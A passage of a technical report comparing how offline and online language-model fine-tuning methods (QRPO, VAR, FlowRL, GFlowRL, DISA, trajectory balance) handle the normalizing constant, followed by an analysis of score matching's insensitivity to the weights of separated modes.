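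The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2. Matrenok and colleagues trained 225 models with each method and used separate data to select the best one. SimPO uses length-normalized log-probabilities and no reference policy. REBEL fits the difference between two log-ratios to the difference between two numerical rewards, so the normalizing constant cancels, as it does in DPO.

| Model and data | DPO | SimPO | REBEL | QRPO |
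|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 47.7% | 49.2% | 46.3% | 50.6% |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 39.4% | 47.0% | 39.5% | 49.8% |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 42.1% | 44.0% | 40.7% | 44.4% |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 38.8% | 38.8% | 31.5% | 38.8% |

On LeetCode programming problems, where the reward was the share of tests passed, QRPO reached 32.7%, DPO 30.2% and REBEL 26.1%. The comparison with REBEL is the most informative about the constant, because both methods use numerical rewards. QRPO did better than REBEL in every case, though the switch to quantiles may also have helped. Both methods favoured long answers less than DPO and SimPO did, so that benefit seems to come from numerical rewards and not from keeping the constant.

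QRPO sets an absolute target for the probability of each labelled response, which fixes the common multiplier that DPO leaves free. But it doesn't make rewards comparable across prompts. In the two-prompt example, the better response has quantile 1 and the worse one 0.5 for both prompts, so the quantiles don't show that the hard prompt's rewards are lower and further apart.

### Estimates from the responses at hand

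Two other methods keep the original rewards and estimate Z(x) from responses already in the dataset. *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning* uses the sum over the labelled responses to the prompt,

$$\widehat Z(x) = \sum_{j} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y_j)/\beta}.$$

This leaves out every unlabelled response, so it doesn't estimate the full constant. In the earlier example, responses A, B and C have reference probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 and rewards 0, log 4 and 0. If only A and B have labels, the estimate at β = 1 is 1.6, whereas the full constant is 1.9. The target probabilities for A and B are then 0.25 and 0.75, which leaves nothing for C. In general, the targets sum to one over the labelled responses, so a policy that matches them gives every other response zero probability.

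The error is very large for long texts. If each labelled response has a reference probability of around e⁻¹⁰⁰, then log Ẑ(x) is near −100, whereas the true value for standardized rewards at β = 1 is usually within a few nats of zero. With a single response per prompt, the response's own term cancels from the target, so the target probability is 1 whatever the reward.

The method's results don't depend strongly on the estimate. GPT-4o preferred a Mistral 7B model trained this way to a fine-tuned baseline in 88.6% of comparisons. Keeping only a quarter of the responses, which for UltraFeedback means one per prompt, still gave 85.1%, even though the reward then has no effect on the target in the published formula. Removing Ẑ(x) gave 86.7%. This amounts to assuming Z(x) = 1, which is much closer to the true constant than Ẑ(x) is, so the small benefit of including Ẑ(x) can't come from estimating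 Z(x) accurately. The paper also reports that the policies stayed close to the reference, which is hard to reconcile with such extreme targets unless the implementation rescales the probabilities. GPT-4o preferred the method to DRO about 85 to 90% of the time on UltraFeedback prompts, but only 50 to 60% of the time on four outside benchmarks.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF in an SFT Way*, instead use all B responses in a training batch, including those written for other prompts. Their method, VAR, fine-tunes the policy on responses with weights $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}/\widehat Z(x)$, where

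$$\widehat Z(x_i) = \frac1B\sum_{j=1}^{B} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j\mid x_i)\,e^{r(x_i,y_j)/\beta}.$$

If the batch were a uniform sample of all possible texts, this average would approach Z(x) divided by the number of possible texts. That number is the same for every prompt, so dividing by it would only rescale the learning rate. Du and colleagues assume the batch is such a sample, but its responses were written for particular prompts. A reply to a question about cooking has almost no probability as an answer to one about tax law, so the response written for the prompt usually accounts for nearly all of the sum. The reward then cancels, and the weight becomes about $B/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x_i)$. Du and colleagues show that the variance of the estimate falls as B grows from 2 to 8, but this doesn't make it an estimate of Z(x).

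An unbiased estimate would average $e^{r/\beta}$ over responses sampled from the reference policy for the same prompt, without the factor π_ref. When Du and colleagues sampled dedicated responses for each prompt, the average score on four benchmarks was 68.3, compared with 68.4 for the batch estimate. Weighted fine-tuning can tolerate an error in Z(x) that is shared by all responses to a prompt, because the error only changes how much that prompt counts, and a flexible enough policy has the same optimum. This doesn't apply to an estimate that depends mainly on the response being weighted, because its error differs between responses to the same prompt.

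With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, VAR averaged 68.4, compared with 57.4 for DPO and 61.8 before training. About four fifths of its lead over DPO came from the coding test HumanEval, on which DPO's score fell from 64.6 to 33.5. In chat tests with another model, VAR scored slightly lower than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and higher on Arena-Hard, which has harder requests.

### The cost of numerical rewards

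All of these offline losses need a numerical reward for each response. QRPO also needs reference responses with rewards (between 1 and 20 per prompt in the experiments), and DRO needs a second network. VAR needs a reward for every pairing of a prompt with a response in the batch, which is 64 rewards for a batch of eight. Du and colleagues computed these rewards before training, and an epoch then took 37 minutes, compared with 32 for DPO.

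Richemond and colleagues argue that ratings of single responses are cheaper to collect than preferences, because users can give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down while using a product. Feedback in ordinary conversation is much sparser. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, Peng and colleagues found that 82% expressed no clear opinion of the previous response, 17% were negative and 1% were positive.

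A reward model trained on preference pairs can supply the rewards for QRPO and DRO, because its arbitrary offset for each prompt doesn't change the target policy. In QRPO, the offset leaves the quantiles the same. In DRO, the value function can shift by the same amount, though it is harder to learn if the offsets vary erratically between prompts.

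## Estimating the constant while matching a reward distribution online

The offline losses that keep log Z(x) train on a fixed set of responses. Online methods draw fresh responses from the current policy and use them to fit both the policy and the constant. They are meant to train a model that can solve a problem in several ways, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning often converges on one.

### Why matching should keep more than one answer

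Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B, and one wrong answer, C. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for the wrong one. Any policy that never produces C has the highest possible expected reward, even if it never produces B either. Gradient ascent on the expected reward also favours whichever correct answer is already more common. If each answer has its own adjustable score, then

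$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \big(\pi(A)-\pi(B)\big)\,\pi(C),$$

so A keeps pulling ahead of B as long as the policy still makes mistakes. By the time 99% of its answers are correct, A is four times as common as B, when it was only twice as common at the start.

The distribution proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$ keeps the ratio of A to B at two to one for every β, because they have the same reward. At β = 0.42 it is (0.66, 0.33, 0.01), which also gives a correct answer 99% of the time. A policy that samples from this distribution would lose no accuracy and keep both answers.

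*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces mode collapse to the expected-reward objective and describes a KL penalty as a way to counteract it that needs careful tuning. It proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome instead. But besides slowing the collapse, a KL penalty makes π* the optimum, and Fawkes and Hartford (2026) point out in *f-Trajectory Balance* that π* is also the target of distribution matching.

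Matching doesn't guarantee diversity either. At β = 1/15, a typical setting for these methods, lowering B's reward from 1 to 0.9 would make A nine times as common as B in the target distribution.

### Trajectory balance and FlowRL

The matching losses come from work on generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which build an object step by step and aim to produce each object with probability proportional to its reward. *Trajectory balance* (2022) introduced the loss that most language-model versions use. In general, the loss includes a second policy that accounts for the different orders in which the same object could be built. A language model writes a text in only one order, so that term drops out. With $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$ as the reward, the loss becomes

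$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TB}} = \left(\log Z_\phi(x) + \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)^{2}.$$

If the loss is zero for every response, the policy equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}/Z_\phi$. The policy's probabilities sum to one, so $Z_\phi$ must be the true normalizing constant. Apart from a scale factor, the loss has the same formula as DRO's offline loss, but it uses responses from the current policy instead of a fixed dataset.

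Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) adapted the loss to long chains of reasoning in *FlowRL*. A network with three layers predicts log Z(x) from the average of the language model's hidden states for the prompt. The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FlowRL}} = w\left(\log Z_\phi(x) + \frac{1}{|y|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \frac{\hat r}{\beta}\right)^{2}.$$

Here $\hat r$ is the reward minus the average reward of the eight responses to the same prompt, divided by their standard deviation. Zhu and colleagues divide the log-ratio by the length |y| because gradients exploded on responses of up to 8,000 tokens. The weight w is the ratio of the response's current probability to its probability when it was sampled, clipped to stay near 1. It corrects for updating the policy several times on the same batch. Without it, the average mathematics score of the 7-billion-parameter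 model fell from 35.6% to 26.7%. Their β, which they set to 15, is 1/β in this report's notation.

The mathematics scores below are averages over six benchmarks, and the coding model is a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. PPO, like GRPO, is a reinforcement-learning method that maximizes reward.

| Test | Before training | GRPO | PPO | FlowRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
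| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 23.0% | 32.5% | 32.0% | 35.6% |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-32B | 22.7% | 38.3% | 43.3% | 48.4% |
| LiveCodeBench | 30.7% | 32.8% | 35.1% | 37.4% |
| Codeforces rating | 887 | 1,314 | 1,403 | 1,549 |
| HumanEval+ | 80.9% | 80.1% | 82.3% | 83.3% |

The smaller FlowRL model beat GRPO by ten points on MATH-500 but trailed it by ten on AMC 2023. Zhu and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini to rate how varied each model's solutions to AIME problems were. FlowRL's rating was nearly double that of PPO, the next highest.

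### Replacing the learned constant with noise

In *GFlowRL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether FlowRL's network for log Z(x) was useful. At each step, they replaced its output with a random number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, chosen to resemble the network's usual outputs. Average math accuracy was 36.19% with noise and 35.61% with the network, so they concluded that the learned constant had effectively no influence on the policy.

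Their result for the 32-billion-parameter model is the opposite, with 44.7% for noise and 48.4% for the network. Both comparisons may be imperfectly controlled, because the FlowRL scores in the tables match Zhu and colleagues' published scores on every benchmark, but Liu and colleagues list 16 responses per prompt in their own settings, twice as many as Zhu and colleagues used.

Training with the network was also unstable. In a published log of a FlowRL run, 55 of 421 steps had a gradient norm above one million, and the median norm of the other steps was about 1,100. GRPO's average norm was 0.24.

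GFlowRL therefore has no network for the constant. It estimates log Z(x) from the G responses already sampled for the prompt:

$$\widehat{\log Z}(x) = \frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\left(\frac{r(x,y_i)}{\beta} + \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x)\right),$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that produced the responses. If that policy already equals the target, every term in the sum is exactly log Z(x). The method treats the estimate as a fixed number when it computes gradients, and it clips large residuals (the quantity inside the square).

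GFlowRL scored 40.9% in mathematics with the 7B model and 50.4% with the 32B model. In coding, it scored 38.6% on LiveCodeBench, 1,646 on Codeforces and 84.9% on HumanEval+. It beat FlowRL on every row of the table. With a 14B model, its Codeforces rating was 2,048, compared with 1,904 for FlowRL. FlowRL failed to converge on two mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. GFlowRL scored 78.3% in mathematics on the 30B model and 83.4% on the 235B model, one to three points above GRPO.

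Clipping accounts for much of this lead. Without it, the 7B model's math accuracy dropped to 37.0%, 1.4 points above FlowRL. The average gradient norm without clipping was still only 0.6, so clipping can't be the main reason GFlowRL is more stable.

### Why a wrong constant can be harmless

It seems odd that a method for matching a normalized distribution should work with a random normalizing constant. Let η be the error in the constant, $\log Z_\phi(x) - \log Z(x)$. The residual is then $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi^*) + \eta$, and the gradient for one sampled response is

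$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{TB}} = 2\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi^*(y\mid x)} + \eta\right)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

If the responses come from the current policy, the average of the last factor is zero because the policy's probabilities always sum to one:

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

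The error η is the same for every response to the prompt, so the term it adds to the gradient, $2\eta\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, has an expected value of zero. The expected gradient is therefore twice the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^*)$, which *GFlowNets and variational inference* (Whitammer, Lahlou and colleagues, 2022) proves for GFlowNets. Any estimate of the constant that doesn't depend on the response, even a random number, gives the same expected update. A poor estimate adds variance, because the extra term averages to zero only over many samples.

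In FlowRL the added variance is tiny. When half the responses to a prompt are correct, the normalized rewards are +1 and −1, so the reward term in the residual is +15 or −15. Adding noise with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1 raises the residual's mean square by about half a percent. The normalized rewards also average zero within each group, so the constant matters little. The noise test could therefore hardly have changed the 7B result, and the drop of nearly four points at 32B probably has another cause, such as differences between training runs.

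Liu and colleagues attribute the exploding gradients to badly calibrated values of log Z(x). The same numbers make this doubtful, because values as small as the ones they simulated with noise can't raise the policy's gradient a millionfold. The network may have produced far larger values at the unstable steps, or the gradients that exploded may have been those of the network's own weights.

FlowRL also departs slightly from the derivation by dividing the log-ratio by the response length. The error η then multiplies the average of $\frac{1}{|y|}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, which equals the gradient of the expected value of 1/|y|. This gradient isn't zero when lengths vary. A constant that is too high pushes the policy toward longer responses, and one that is too low toward shorter ones. Clipping the weights w also leaves a small remainder.

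### What the batch mean measures

The formula for π* turns each term in GFlowRL's estimate into $\log Z(x) + \log\pi^*(y_i\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x)$. Averaging over responses from $\pi_{\text{old}}$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\widehat{\log Z}(x)\big] = \log Z(x) - \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The batch mean therefore underestimates log Z(x) until the policy reaches the target, and sampling more responses doesn't remove the gap. In the example with two correct answers, log Z(x) is 2.30, but the batch mean averages 2.16 at the start of training. The gap is much larger at smaller β: if the reference policy is right half the time and β = 0.05, log Z(x) is 19.3 and the batch mean starts at 10. PACED-RL's learned constant tracked accuracy for the same reason.

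This underestimate helps when training on fresh samples. The best constant to subtract keeps the residuals small, and the batch mean centres them on zero. With the exact constant, the residuals would average $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi^*)$, or 9.3 in the last example, which would usually make the gradient noisier. Whitammer and colleagues show that a learned log Z follows a running average of the same quantity during training, so the network and the batch mean both serve as reinforcement learning baselines. *PowerFlow* (2026) describes its learned constant as reducing gradient variance, and *On Divergence Measures for Training GFlowNets* (2024) suggests minimizing the KL divergence directly, which avoids estimating the constant.

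As printed, GFlowRL's formulas don't centre the residuals exactly, because the estimate uses the log-ratio of the whole response, while the residual divides that log-ratio by the response's length.

Fawkes and Hartford describe a version that requires less computation. The developers of the Kimi K1.5 and K2 models used this version, which replaces log Z with the average reward in the batch, divided by β. If the reference is the policy that just produced the responses, all the log-ratios are zero and the two estimates are equal.

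### Removing the constant by comparing samples

A loss can also cancel log Z by comparing the responses in a batch. Let $d_i = \log\big(\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)\big) - r(x,y_i)/\beta$. At the target, every $d_i$ equals −log Z(x), so the log-variance loss penalizes how much these numbers vary:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LV}} = \frac1G\sum_i (d_i-\bar d)^2 = \frac{1}{2G^2}\sum_{i,j}(d_i-d_j)^2.$$

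The second form is a sum over pairs of responses to one prompt, and the constant cancels in each pair as it does in DPO. *VarGrad* (2020) connects the loss to a standard variance-reduction technique that uses the other samples in the batch as the baseline for each one. It also gives conditions under which the resulting gradient is less noisy than the plain estimate.

The gradient of this loss is $\frac2G\sum_i(d_i-\bar d)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$. GFlowRL has the same gradient on fresh samples if we leave out clipping and length normalization, because its estimate of log Z is $-\bar d$. Liu and colleagues nevertheless report that the log-variance loss barely improved on the untrained model. They seem to mean the result labelled "ConstantLogZ", which is 25.3%, compared with 37.0% for GFlowRL without clipping. The treatment of the constant can't explain that difference, so it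 must come from details such as length normalization and the weights on older samples.

A low log-variance loss doesn't show that the policy has reached the target. Suppose training in the earlier example ends with A at 0.99, C at 0.01 and B at one in a million. The target gives B a third of the probability, yet the log-variance loss is only 0.002, because the ratio of A to C is nearly right and B almost never appears in a batch. Trajectory balance with a learned constant gives the same low loss, because the constant settles at 1.90, the batch mean for this policy, instead of the exact value, 2.30. With the exact constant, the loss would be 0.16. A developer could see from the higher loss that something is missing, but using the exact constant wouldn't help the policy recover B, because the expected gradient on fresh samples is the same for any constant.

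### Estimating the constant before training

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DISA*, estimate the constant before reinforcement learning begins and then freeze it. The true Z(x) depends on the reference policy and the reward but not on the policy in training, so a developer needs to estimate it only once. Sampling from the reference policy works badly on hard problems because it rarely produces a correct answer. DISA samples from a stronger model q instead and corrects for the difference with importance weights:

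$$Z(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\right].$$

For each of 17,000 mathematics questions, Wang and colleagues averaged the weights of eight responses from a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and took the logarithm of the average. They then trained a small network to predict the result from the prompt. Averaging the logarithms of the weights instead would bias the estimate downward, and more samples wouldn't reduce that bias. GFlowRL's batch mean has the same kind of bias because it averages logarithms, with the current policy as q.

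The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that weights whole responses instead of tokens.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GSPO | FlowRL | DISA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.4% | 32.8% | 29.3% | 33.2% | 33.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 29.7% | 49.4% | 62.7% | 64.8% | 65.5% |

DISA beats FlowRL by less than one point on both models. It beats fine-tuning on the stronger model's correct responses by 5.7 and 13.8 points, so the benefit doesn't come only from imitating that model.

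Another test seems to contradict the noise experiment. When a 4-billion-parameter model replaced the 235-billion-parameter one as the source of samples, DISA's accuracy fell from 65.5% to 37.1%. If a random constant is harmless, a somewhat worse estimate shouldn't lower accuracy by 28 points.

The size of the error may explain part of this. With normalized rewards of ±1 and 1/β = 15, log Z(x) must lie between −15 and 15, because Z(x) is an average of $e^{r/\beta}$. But if two models differ by 0.1 nats per token, the importance weights for a 1,000-token response typically contain a factor of about $e^{-100}$. Eight samples could then easily give an estimate near −85, which is impossible for the true constant. An error of 70 or more would swamp the reward term in the residual and make even an unbiased gradient very noisy. (Dividing the log-ratios by length would avoid these extreme values,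 but the result would no longer estimate Z.)

Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to noisier estimates from the weaker model. But noisier estimates should have been harder to predict, and the network predicted the held-out estimates about equally well with either model. The weaker model's estimates may instead have been consistently wrong, in which case the network's low validation error would not measure how close its predictions were to Z(x).

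### When the samples come from another policy

The error η cancels in expectation only when the responses are sampled from the current policy. If they come from a different distribution μ, the error adds $2\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta]$ to the expected gradient, which is generally not zero.

In an example from Wang and colleagues, responses A and B have rewards log 2 and 0. The reference policy gives each probability one half, and β = 1, so the target gives A probability 0.67. The table shows the final probability of A under trajectory balance when training starts from the reference policy and the constant is frozen.

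| Error in log Z | Fresh samples | Fixed data, half A and half B | Fixed data, 90% A and 10% B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| +2 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.09 |

When the constant is too low, the loss treats every response in the data as too unlikely, so training pulls the policy toward the data, as ordinary fine-tuning does. A constant that is too high pushes the policy away from the data. With the right constant, the mixture of responses doesn't matter as long as both kinds occur.

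Most reinforcement learning on language models falls between these cases. Developers sample a large batch and update the policy several times before sampling again, so later updates use responses from a slightly older policy. Weighting each response by $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{old}}$ restores the cancellation exactly, but developers clip these weights for stability. An error in the constant matters more when the policy moves further between batches.

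Even with fresh samples, if the constant is wrong, a developer who chooses the checkpoint with the lowest loss could pick the worse policy. Wang and colleagues calculate that, with an error of −2, the average loss is 4 at the target but only 3.63 for a policy that gives A a probability of 0.9. The expected update at the target is still zero, because every response has the same residual there and the average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ is zero.

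### Whether the policies matched their targets

The reported gains in diversity are weak evidence that any of these policies matched its target. FlowRL's target strongly favors correct answers. At 1/β = 15, a difference of 2 in normalized reward multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{30}$, or about ten trillion. If the reference policy solved a problem once in a million attempts, the target policy would fail about once in ten million. The trained models averaged 35.6% and 48.4% on test questions. Those scores don't directly measure the match on training questions, but they give little reason to think the policies came close to their targets.

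Length normalization makes the target more extreme still. Liu and colleagues show that with it, the loss is zero only if

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(|y|\,\big(\hat r/\beta - \log Z_\phi(x)\big)\Big).$$

For responses of 1,000 tokens, this is like dividing β by 1,000. When lengths vary, the log Z term also differs between responses and no longer acts as a normalizing constant. Liu and colleagues consider this distortion mild because lengths usually vary little within a group of responses.

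Length normalization also makes the matching term small in each update. If training has changed the log-probability of a 1,000-token response by 50 nats, the normalized log-ratio is 0.05, while the reward term is about 15. The update is almost the same as one that maximizes the normalized reward. FlowRL may well produce more varied solutions than GRPO, but the cause could be another difference between the methods, such as how they weight and clip old samples. A comparison with GRPO at an equivalent KL penalty would be more informative. Liu and colleagues list a KL coefficient of zero in their settings.

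The diversity ratings are hard to interpret. In Wang and colleagues' test, GPT-4o-mini rated the variety of solutions to 60 AIME problems from 1 to 5. The untrained Qwen2.5-7B model scored highest, with 3.90, followed by DISA with 3.72, FlowRL with 3.40 and GRPO with 3.02. A high rating may therefore mean only that training changed the model less. Liu and colleagues, using a similar scale, gave GFlowRL 3.93, FlowRL 2.64 and GRPO 1.21, so ratings from different papers can't be compared. Greater variety also didn't lead to many more solved problems. With 16 attempts at each coding problem, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 51.5% on average when trained with DISA and 50.8% when trained with GRPO.

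Liu and colleagues also ran a test with a known target, a mixture of three Gaussians in 100 dimensions. After 500 steps, GRPO had collapsed onto one of the three. FlowRL's samples were diverse but didn't match the target: they were spread almost uniformly, whether or not noise replaced its constant. GFlowRL's samples came closest to the target's shape.

A known target allows better measures than a diversity rating. *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (2026) draws a million samples from each trained policy and compares their density with the target's on a grid. It also assigns each sample to the nearest mode to find how much probability each mode received, and calculates recall, the share of the target's samples that lie near generated ones. Recall falls when a policy has dropped a mode, even if everything it still produces is good.

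The choice of divergence affects which modes survive. On fresh samples, trajectory balance follows the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^*)$, which Fawkes and Hartford describe as mode-seeking because it penalizes missing parts of the target only weakly. They derive a loss for every f-divergence. With $\Delta = \log(\pi_\theta/\pi^*)$, the loss for $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$ is $\Delta + e^{-\Delta} - 1$, which grows exponentially in $-\Delta$ when the policy gives a response too little probability. Models trained with their losses of this kind found more modes on a synthetic grid, and language models trained with them had higher entropy. But a loss can penalize a missing answer only if that answer appears in the samples, so a policy that produces B once in a million attempts will need exploration or data from another source.

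When a language model is trained with a fixed reward of 1 or 0, the constant depends only on β and the reference policy's accuracy. Developers can estimate that accuracy by sampling, without summing over every possible response, unless correct answers are very rare. Subtracting the batch mean for the trained policy from log Z(x) gives that policy's KL divergence from the target. In the example with two correct answers, the target and the policy that has all but lost B are both 99% correct, but the divergence is zero for the target and 0.40 nats for the collapsed policy, up from 0.14 nats before training.

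## Score matching and the lost weights of separate modes

In online training, a policy can lose a correct answer because that answer stops appearing in its samples. Score matching, which trains image models without a normalizing constant, has a related weakness. A model can learn what each kind of image looks like and still get their proportions wrong, because the data contain almost no images between the kinds.

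### Differentiating the constant away

Images are continuous outcomes, so the log-density has a gradient with respect to the outcome y. This gradient is the score function. (It is unrelated to the positive score that an unnormalized model gives each outcome.) If the model is $p_\theta(y) = e^{-E_\theta(y)}/Z_\theta$, then

$$s_\theta(y) = \nabla_y\log p_\theta(y) = -\nabla_y E_\theta(y) - \nabla_y\log Z_\theta = -\nabla_y E_\theta(y).$$

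The last step holds because $Z_\theta$ is the same for every y. Score matching, which Hyvärinen proposed in 2005, fits the model's score function to that of the data distribution p by minimizing the Fisher divergence:

$$\mathrm{FD}(p\,\|\,p_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\big\|s_\theta(y)-\nabla_y\log p(y)\big\|^2.$$

(Some papers put a factor of ½ in front.) No one knows the score function of the data, but integration by parts removes it. When we expand the square, the only term that involves both score functions is

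$$-2\int p\;s_\theta\cdot\nabla_y\log p\;dy = -2\int s_\theta\cdot\nabla_y p\;dy = 2\int p\;\nabla_y\!\cdot s_\theta\;dy,$$

provided that $p\,s_\theta$ vanishes at infinity. Up to a constant that doesn't depend on the model, the loss is therefore

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SM}} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\big[\|s_\theta(y)\|^2 + 2\,\nabla_y\!\cdot s_\theta(y)\big].$$

*Learning Deep Kernels for Exponential Family Densities* (Wenliang, Sutherland and colleagues, 2019) points out that a developer who needs a normalized model can estimate Z once, after training with score matching, instead of at every step.

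The loss works for the bell curve from the introduction. The curve's score function is −y/σ², so the loss is $\mathbb{E}[y^2]/\sigma^4 - 2/\sigma^2$, which is lowest when σ² equals the mean square of the data. Maximizing likelihood without Z would instead drive σ to infinity.

The term $\nabla_y\cdot s_\theta$ requires a second derivative of the log-density in every dimension. According to *A Stochastic Analysis Perspective on Diffusion Models* (2026), this cost is why large models rarely use the loss in its direct form. Denoising score matching is cheaper. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation τ to a data point y to get a noisy point $\tilde y$, and minimizes

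$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DSM}} = \mathbb{E}\left\|s_\theta(\tilde y) + \frac{\tilde y - y}{\tau^2}\right\|^2.$$

The network learns to predict the direction from the noisy image to the clean one. Many clean images could have produced the same noisy one, so the best prediction is the average of the directions toward them, and this average equals the score function of the noisy distribution. The denoising loss at a given noise level is thus the Fisher divergence plus a constant that training can't change. Diffusion models train one network at many noise levels. To generate an image, they start from pure noise and follow the learned score functions down to the lowest noise level.

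### What the slopes leave open

A score function gives the slope of the log-density at each point. Adding up the slopes along a path from a to b gives log p(b) − log p(a). If a path through the region of positive density connects any two points in it, the score function determines every ratio of densities, and normalization then determines the density itself. If the region splits into k disconnected parts, the score function doesn't determine their relative weights, which leaves k − 1 numbers free. Zhang, Barber and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Healing the Blindness of Score Matching*, prove that on a connected region the Fisher divergence is zero only if the distributions are equal, while on disconnected regions it can be zero for different ones. DPO has the same problem when the compared responses form k groups with no comparisons between them.

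In many models the density between modes (separate peaks of the distribution) is tiny but not zero, so the weights of the modes are identifiable in principle. Suppose the data come from two Gaussians with variance 1, one centred at −5 with weight 0.3 and the other at 5 with weight 0.7. A model has the same two Gaussians but with the weights swapped. The KL divergence is about 0.34 nats, so the error is large. If w is the weight of the right-hand mode, the score function of the mixture is

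$$s(y) = -y - 5 + 10\,r(y), \qquad r(y) = \sigma\!\left(10y + \log\frac{w}{1-w}\right),$$

where r(y) is the probability that a point at y came from the right-hand mode. Near −5 this probability is practically 0 and near 5 it is practically 1, whatever w is. The data's score function and the model's differ by 4 at y = 0, but by only 0.13 at a distance of 0.5 from zero. The area between the two curves is 2 log(7/3), or 1.69, which is exactly the error in the log-odds of the two modes. About 98% of that area lies within 0.5 of zero, and only about three data points in a million fall there. Averaged over the data, the squared difference comes to 8×10⁻⁶, which is the Fisher divergence.

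A dataset of 100,000 points would usually contain none in this central region. The error is even harder to detect in the denoising loss because of that loss's constant term. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, the loss is about 99 for the correct model, and swapping the weights adds about 0.000009.

Wenliang and Kanagawa (2020), in *Blindness of score-based methods to isolated components and mixing proportions*, prove that the Fisher divergence between two such mixtures approaches zero as the modes move apart, whatever weights each mixture has. The argument extends to any number of modes of any shape, as long as each data point clearly belongs to one of them. They also show that the divergence can be near zero when the model has a mode that the data lack. In one of their examples, all the data come from one Gaussian, but the model gives that Gaussian 0.1% of its probability and gives the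 other 99.9% to a second, isolated Gaussian. The Fisher divergence, including the factor of ½, is 1.6×10⁻⁶.

*Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Score Matching in Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) shows that training can also end at a wrong distribution in a simple case, where the target is a single Gaussian and the model is a mixture of two. Gradient descent on the usual Fisher divergence, which averages over the target's distribution, converged to an incorrect mixture. Gradient descent on a version that averages over the model's distribution recovered the target almost perfectly. But that version requires the target's score function wherever the model produces samples, and a dataset alone doesn't provide it.

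For discrete data, ratios of neighbouring probabilities can replace the gradients used in score matching. *Generalised Bayesian Inference for Discrete Intractable Likelihood* (Matsubara, Knoblauch and colleagues, 2022) builds a discrete Fisher divergence from ratios such as p(y−1)/p(y), in which Z cancels. This divergence is zero only when the two distributions are equal, but it is still insensitive to the weights of separate modes, as the paper demonstrates on a mixture of two Poisson distributions. If the Poisson means were 5 and 50, for example, the weights would affect the ratios mainly at counts of 19 and 20, each of which would occur less than once in a million draws. A similar loss for text, with neighbours that differ in one token, would probably have the same difficulty, because changing a refusal into a helpful answer one token at a time would produce garbled texts that hardly anyone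 writes.

The mode weights missing from the loss are easy to estimate from the data. Counting how many of 1,000 points lie to the left of zero gives the weight of the left-hand mode to within about 1.5 percentage points. Wenliang, Sutherland and colleagues suggest a similar workaround: cluster the data, fit a model to each cluster, and weight each model by the number of points in its cluster. They warn that clustering may be difficult in high dimensions, where samples are sparse but not fully separated.

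Zhang and colleagues instead mix the data with samples from a broad Gaussian that fills the gap between modes. They train on the mixture and subtract the Gaussian afterwards. On a target with four separate Gaussians in two dimensions, this reduced the KL divergence from 3.52 to 0.17. The subtraction requires a normalized density, so they still have to estimate Z, but only once.

### Why diffusion models often recover the weights

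Diffusion models also train on score functions at high noise, where the modes overlap. A common noising process shrinks the data toward zero as the noise grows. In the example, this keeps the variance of each Gaussian at 1 and moves the two centres together. The table shows the Fisher divergence between the data and the model with swapped weights as the centres get closer.

| Centres of the modes | Fisher divergence |
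|---|---|
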